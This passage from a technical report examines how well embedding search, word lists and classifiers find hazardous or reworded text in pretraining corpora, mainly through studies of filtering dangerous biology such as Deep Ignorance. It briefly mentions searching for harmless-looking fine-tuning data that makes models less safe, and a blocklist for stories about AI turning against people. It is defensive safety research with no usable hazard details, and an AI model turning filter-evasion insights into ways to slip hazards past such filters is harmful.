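| Encoder trained on random wrong passages | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Encoder also trained on misleading passages | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

Every method got worse, but the first encoder lost its whole lead over BM25. Some of the decline may not be real, because some of the added passages also answered the queries but weren't labelled as correct.

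To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych filled the index with random strings of letters. With 100,000 strings, the better encoder ranked at least one above the right passage for 2.1% of queries. With 100 million, it did so for 7.0%, while BM25 never ranked a random string above the right passage. Cutting the vectors from 768 numbers to 128 raised the 7.0% only to 8.1%, so the size of the index mattered more than the number of dimensions. They also tested the question-answering system of Karpukhin and colleagues by putting random text under real Wikipedia titles. For 12% of questions, one of these pages ranked above the right passage, probably because its title was on the right topic.

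Newer encoders have the same problem as these older ones. When Archish S and colleagues added a million web passages to a collection used for checking scientific claims, recall in the top ten fell by about 20%. The 22-point fall in the Octen-WebGR tests came from a much larger index.

Archish S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant passages roughly follow a normal distribution, so we can estimate how a reworded copy would rank in a full corpus. Suppose the copy scores five standard deviations above the average irrelevant passage. About one irrelevant passage in 3.5 million would score higher. The copy would almost certainly rank first among 10,000 passages, but in FineWeb-Edu about 1,500 chunks would outrank it, and a judge given the top 1,000 would not see it. At six standard deviations, only about five chunks would outrank it. The real number could be much higher, because a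 web corpus contains many passages on the same topic, and their scores are not random.

### Why E may lie closer to A than D does

Sentence E, which mentions both chemicals but no danger, is one of those passages on the same topic. Nobody has measured how close it lies to A, but an encoder would probably place it closer to A than it would place D, the accident story that names neither chemical.

In most of encoders' training pairs, topic is a reliable clue to which texts belong together, and E has the same topic as A. To connect D with A, an encoder would have to infer what was in the bottles, and D doesn't contain enough information to be sure. D's vector also has to match searches about bathrooms, coughing and accidents at home.

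A toy example with three invented features shows how much depends on what an encoder has learned to emphasise. The features are household chemicals, physical harm and storytelling, and A's vector is (2, 2, 0):

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with A | Cosine with A if harm counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the reworded warning | (2, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D, the accident | (0, 1, 2) | 0.32 | 0.79 |
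| E, the harmless sentence | (2, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, E is much closer to A than D is. Giving more weight to harm reverses the order, but a story about a woman coughing with flu could have exactly the same three numbers as D, and the search would then rank it as high as D. Real encoders have many more features, but none of them can add a fact that the passage leaves out.

Implied meaning is hard to find in other searches too. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) includes a test with queries about stance, intent and irony, and describes similarity search as known to fail on them.

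### Several vectors, better queries and a judge

GTE-ModernColBERT did better than the other encoders on LIMIT because it keeps a vector for every token. To score a passage, the program finds the closest passage vector for each query vector and averages the results:

score = (1/m) × Σ max (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here m is the number of query vectors, the sum is over those vectors, and the maximum is over the passage's vectors. A long list of other items no longer dilutes the one that matches. In the experiment by Wikum and colleagues, this encoder found 99.8% of the matches for new queries after training on LIMIT.

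*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares single-vector and multi-vector search using one model that can produce either output. The test uses shopping queries with several requirements, such as a garment in black, cream or brown that is also made of denim or satin. With both outputs trained together, the multi-vector output found about twice as many of the right products in its top two results. The paper also proves that for some tasks of this form, a single vector needs exponentially many dimensions, while a set of vectors stays manageable in size.

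Both tests again involve combinations of facts, so the gain on reworded text may be smaller. In a search for A, token vectors should help separate C from E, because "toxic" and "gas" have close counterparts in "poisonous vapour" and none in E. They would help less with D, which has no counterpart for "bleach" or "ammonia". Token vectors also take up far more space. At 128 numbers per token, FineWeb-Edu would need about 360 TB before compression, compared with 44 TB for one large vector per chunk.

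Another approach is to improve the query. Promptriever, which was trained to follow written instructions, had the best single-vector score on LIMIT, and the encoders trained for reasoning lead on BRIGHT. With such an encoder, a searcher could add an instruction to look for accidents as well as warnings. But the instruction changes only the query's vector, so the search may still miss D if D's stored vector doesn't reflect the link between the bottles and dangerous gas. Training a better query encoder is also difficult. When Wikum and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 encoder on BRIGHT, recall was 98% on the training queries but only 25% on new ones.

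A judge is the most effective remedy, provided it receives the right passage. Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 queries of the small LIMIT test in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The best single-vector encoder put only 54% of the matches in its top two. In larger collections, the judge receives only the results of a first search, such as the top 100 in *BracketRank* (2026).

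On the full LIMIT test, even a perfect judge given Promptriever's top 100 results would miss four-fifths of the matches. With BM25's top 100, it would miss only 6%, but BM25 fails when the wording changes. A developer can give the judge the results of both searches, which at most doubles the number of texts to read. That would probably find B and C, but both searches could still miss D.

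## Filtering dangerous biology: whether similarity finds the same hazard in other words

Unlike test questions, which a developer can list completely before removing them from a corpus, dangerous biology can appear in papers, lectures and forum posts that nobody has collected. A developer who wants to keep this knowledge out of a model therefore has only examples to work from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, then compared the models' knowledge.

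The stand-in for the real hazard was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Its makers also collected 24,453 papers on the same subjects. The filter had to remove text like these papers and leave the rest of biology in place.

### A word list followed by a classifier

The filter works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts technical terms from 15,231 of the reference papers. (The researchers kept others for tuning and testing.)
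2. The model drops terms with no bearing on biological risk, and a program drops those that are too common in ordinary biology papers. This leaves 6,178 terms.
3. A program counts the listed terms in every document in the corpus. It keeps any document with fewer than two, without further checks.
4. A classifier, here a small neural network trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scores the documents that remain. If any part of a document scores above a threshold, the program deletes the document.

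The word list kept about 92% of the web documents (375 million of 410 million) from reaching the classifier. The whole procedure, including preparing the classifier's training examples, took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. Based on the paper's itemised figures, running the classifier on every document would have raised this to about 3.5%, or perhaps less, since documents with two listed terms are probably longer than average.

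The filter can miss paraphrases at step 3. Suppose a similar filter for household chemicals had "ammonia" and "chloramine" on its list but not "bleach", which is too common on harmless pages. Sentences A and B contain both listed terms, so the classifier would check them. C gives the same warning but calls the gas "a poisonous vapour", so it contains only one listed term and would stay in the corpus, even if the classifier could have recognised it. D contains neither term, so it would stay too.

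A full-length paper is much harder to reword this thoroughly than a sentence, and with 6,178 terms on the list, most technical discussions will contain at least two of them. The filter is most likely to miss short or informal texts.

### A recall of 98% on text that kept its vocabulary

O'Brien and colleagues found that the word list had 98% recall and 58% precision on labelled test documents. Precision was 44% when the test included web pages.

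The recall figure is of little use for judging reworded text, because all the web pages in the test came from documents that the word list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. It missed about 194 target documents both without the web pages (98.02% recall on 9,782 documents) and with them (98.21% on 10,809).

Three-quarters of the other target documents were rewordings of reference papers, which a language model had turned into articles, lectures and exams. But the instructions for articles and lectures required the model to keep all technical terminology, which is what the word list is used to detect. The test therefore shows that the list can find a paper's content in a new format, but not whether it can still do so when the terms change.

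The researchers didn't measure the error rates on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They looked at samples of what the two-stage filter removed. These included a news story about oil prices and an article about a cancelled college basketball tournament, both of which mention COVID-19.

### What the filtered models knew

Training had two stages, 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions. O'Brien and colleagues tried the word list alone and the list with the classifier at each stage. These are the scores in per cent, where random guessing would score 25:

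| Filter for the first stage | Filter for the second stage | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

The first WMDP-Bio column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. For the second, the model is never shown the four answers together, and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

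Every filter lowered the second score to about the level of guessing, and none reduced general knowledge much. The differences between the filters are small compared with the sampling error, which is about 1.6 points for the first column. The classifier kept many harmless documents that the word list alone would have deleted. The experiment did not test the classifier alone, so it cannot show how much hazardous text the word list missed.

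The researchers argue that recall must have been high because the filtered models knew so little. This is better evidence than the labelled test because it reflects everything in the corpus, including pages nobody would have thought to label. But the unfiltered model had not learned much either, answering only 36% of questions correctly with the choices hidden. A larger model might learn from stray pages the filter missed, even if these models did not. The reference papers also include the ones used to write the test questions, so the test covers the knowledge the filter was best equipped to find.

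The filtered models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the reference papers, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. However, they could answer questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search the web.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that a classifier-based filter reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions, measured relative to random guessing, by 33% without harming its useful abilities.

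### Judging tokens instead of documents

If a page is harmless except for one sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the page or keep the sentence. Models can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that example and filter single tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazard and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

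They labelled single tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They chose about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, to cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

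Next, they trained a low-compute classifier on these labels and ran it on the corpus. The classifier scores every token instead of relying on a word list. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The most effective version replaced each flagged token with a blank marker during training.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods reduced scores on two medical exams to roughly chance, but token filtering did less harm to biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

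When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text.

*DETER* (November 2026), a paper on models that resist tampering, shows how severe this trade-off can be. Its document filter, also for medicine, removed 99% of medical documents in a test, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the filter would have missed 15% of medical documents. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which makes little sense for a hazard if a few missed documents can undo much of the filter's effect. *DETER* reports that a model quickly gets better at the filtered subject once even a few documents get through.

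### Same topic, different use

These classifiers learn to recognise a subject. Rathi and Radford point out that this is only a proxy for what a developer wants to remove, which is text that makes a model more capable of doing harm. Some of that text may not seem to be about the subject at all.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, uses a definition closer to what a filter should catch. A language model decides whether a Wikipedia article contains specific information that would help someone do harm. An article that only discusses a dangerous topic doesn't count. Sharma, Singh and Choudhari (2026) also score biology papers by type of concern, such as whether the work could disrupt countermeasures.

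Like the functional duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, a hazard is defined by what someone could do after reading the text. The bleach sentences show how far this can be from similarity. The cosines below come from the toy vectors used earlier, with one number each for household chemicals, harm and storytelling:

| Sentence | Listed terms | Cosine with A | Harm | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
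| A, the original warning | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | which two products are dangerous together |
| C, the reworded warning | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | the same |
| D, the accident | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | the same, with the labels on the bottles |
| E, the harmless sentence | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | nothing about the danger |

A similarity search for A finds C, which the word list missed. But any threshold low enough to include D also includes E.

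A classifier can do better here if people have labelled enough examples, including harmless ones like E. It could learn from these to ignore the chemicals and score only the harm, and a threshold of 0.5 would then separate D from E. The classifier would still flag a harmless story about coughing with flu.

The harm score is the product of a text's vector and the learned vector (0, 1, 0). A simple classifier like this is therefore an embedding search whose query is learned from labelled examples instead of taken from one known text. Rathi and Radford built their classifiers this way, on top of a small encoder. A developer who has already embedded a corpus could train such a query and run it against the stored vectors without embedding the corpus again.

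Researchers can also use data attribution to estimate a text's effect directly, as the change in a model's behaviour if that text were missing from its training data. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) write that these effects typically can't be predicted from wording or meaning alone. They took one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, trained it further on 130 million tokens, mostly from the reference papers, and estimated how much each token had helped it on WMDP-Bio. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens. The model's loss on the test rose 21 times as much as when they left out a random 10%.

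That is a weak comparison, because a topic classifier would probably also beat random deletion, and Quirke and colleagues did not test one. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it works backwards through an entire training run. In a check on GPT-2, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining the model, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 for three methods that need less computation.

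*Follow the Gradient* (2026) combines the two ideas by searching for examples that have similar effects on the model. Each training example gets a vector that describes how learning from it would change the model. The researchers computed these vectors for 939,343 examples in a popular fine-tuning dataset, which took about an hour on eight H100s. They then removed the 20% most similar to a set of unsafe answers. They wanted to find examples that look harmless but make a model less safe, which a search by meaning would probably miss.

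### Embedding search as a second way to reach the classifier

Embedding search would be most useful in a hazard filter at step 3, alongside the word list. A document would go to the classifier if it contained two listed terms or if its embedding lay close to that of a reference paper. False matches like E would each require only one more check, and C would reach the classifier even though it shares too few terms with A.

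*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to check whether a model's training data contains the answer to a question. It searches by keyword first, and if none of the documents found is relevant, it also searches by embedding before treating the question as unanswerable.

A developer who learns of a new hazard could also run an embedding search on a stored index the same day with a handful of example texts, while a new classifier might need thousands of labelled ones. Multilingual encoders match translations fairly well, whereas the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained only on English text. Embedding the corpus with a small encoder would take about as much compute as running the classifier on all of it.

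Unlike the filters described above, *Bioalignment* (2026) searches by embedding, though for a harmless purpose, to find papers about technical ideas borrowed from nature. The researchers used keywords to narrow down about 3 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed, compared the remaining ones with 100 example abstracts they had written or collected, and kept the closest matches. Because of the keyword step, this search could also miss papers that use other words. That hardly mattered to the researchers, who needed enough good papers for training but didn't need to find every one.

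### What the chosen examples leave out

A hazard filter must find nearly everything, and an embedding search doesn't show what it has missed. Its results depend on the examples. If none of the 100 example texts covers some branch of a subject, documents on that branch may rank below millions of harmless ones, and the classifier will never check them. The examples also can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. For real hazards, the examples are themselves dangerous, and someone has to collect and guard them.

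Word lists have the same weakness. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a handwritten blocklist for removing stories and articles about AI turning against people. The list was meant to catch all 230 examples that the developers had labelled, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Because the list was fitted to those examples, 100% recall on them is poor evidence that it would catch documents the developers had not seen.

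How well such a search works also depends on the category. Ali, Tan and Wang (2025), in *Can machine learning help accelerate article screening for systematic reviews?*, tested software that helps researchers find every relevant article for a review. It saved between 1.2% and 75.6% of the reading, depending on the dataset, while still finding 95% of the relevant articles. It helped most when the relevant articles lay apart from the others in embedding space. Dangerous biology may be a difficult category because research on vaccines and public health covers the same organisms and methods.

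Developers could do more to measure the unknown recall of their filters. In *Deep Ignorance*, 375 million web documents passed the word list without further checks. If one in 100,000 was hazardous, about 3,750 hazardous documents remained in the corpus. A random sample of 300,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and an LLM judge could read that sample for less than $500 at $1 per million tokens. With an error rate like that of NVIDIA's judge, there would be about 24 false alarms, few enough for people to check. The same test would work for an embedding search, but it would still miss texts like D, whose danger the judge might not recognise.

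### Knowledge that no single document states

Every method so far scores one text at a time, but a model learns from all its training texts together. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can work out a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training document named it and the prompt contained none of the distances. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning and found it unreliable, especially in smaller models.

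Later research suggests that this ability extends to a model's own behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe behaviour they learned only from examples.

Joining two separate facts seems harder than finding the pattern behind many hints. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on documents about fictional chatbots. One document might say that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another that a company called Latent released Pangolin. They then asked the model to respond as Latent's assistant. GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one prompt, but overall they did much worse than when the prompt named the chatbot.

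*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an even clearer failure. Models that had learned two invented facts from separate documents could not combine them without writing out their reasoning. They sometimes could if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. This offers some reassurance about hazardous information scattered across documents, but less than it did in 2024, because many current models write out their reasoning. Such a model could recall one fact, write it down and use it to look for the next.

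There are signs of the same problem outside language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on genomes seemed to have learned some of the knowledge its data filter was meant to exclude.

A corpus might contain hundreds of stories like D, each naming two brands of cleaner, and product pages that list each brand's ingredients, but no page that mentions that bleach and ammonia are dangerous together. A model trained on this corpus might still infer the danger, and a filter could prevent that only by deleting the stories or the ingredient lists, which are harmless separately. A developer can detect such an inference only by testing the trained model.
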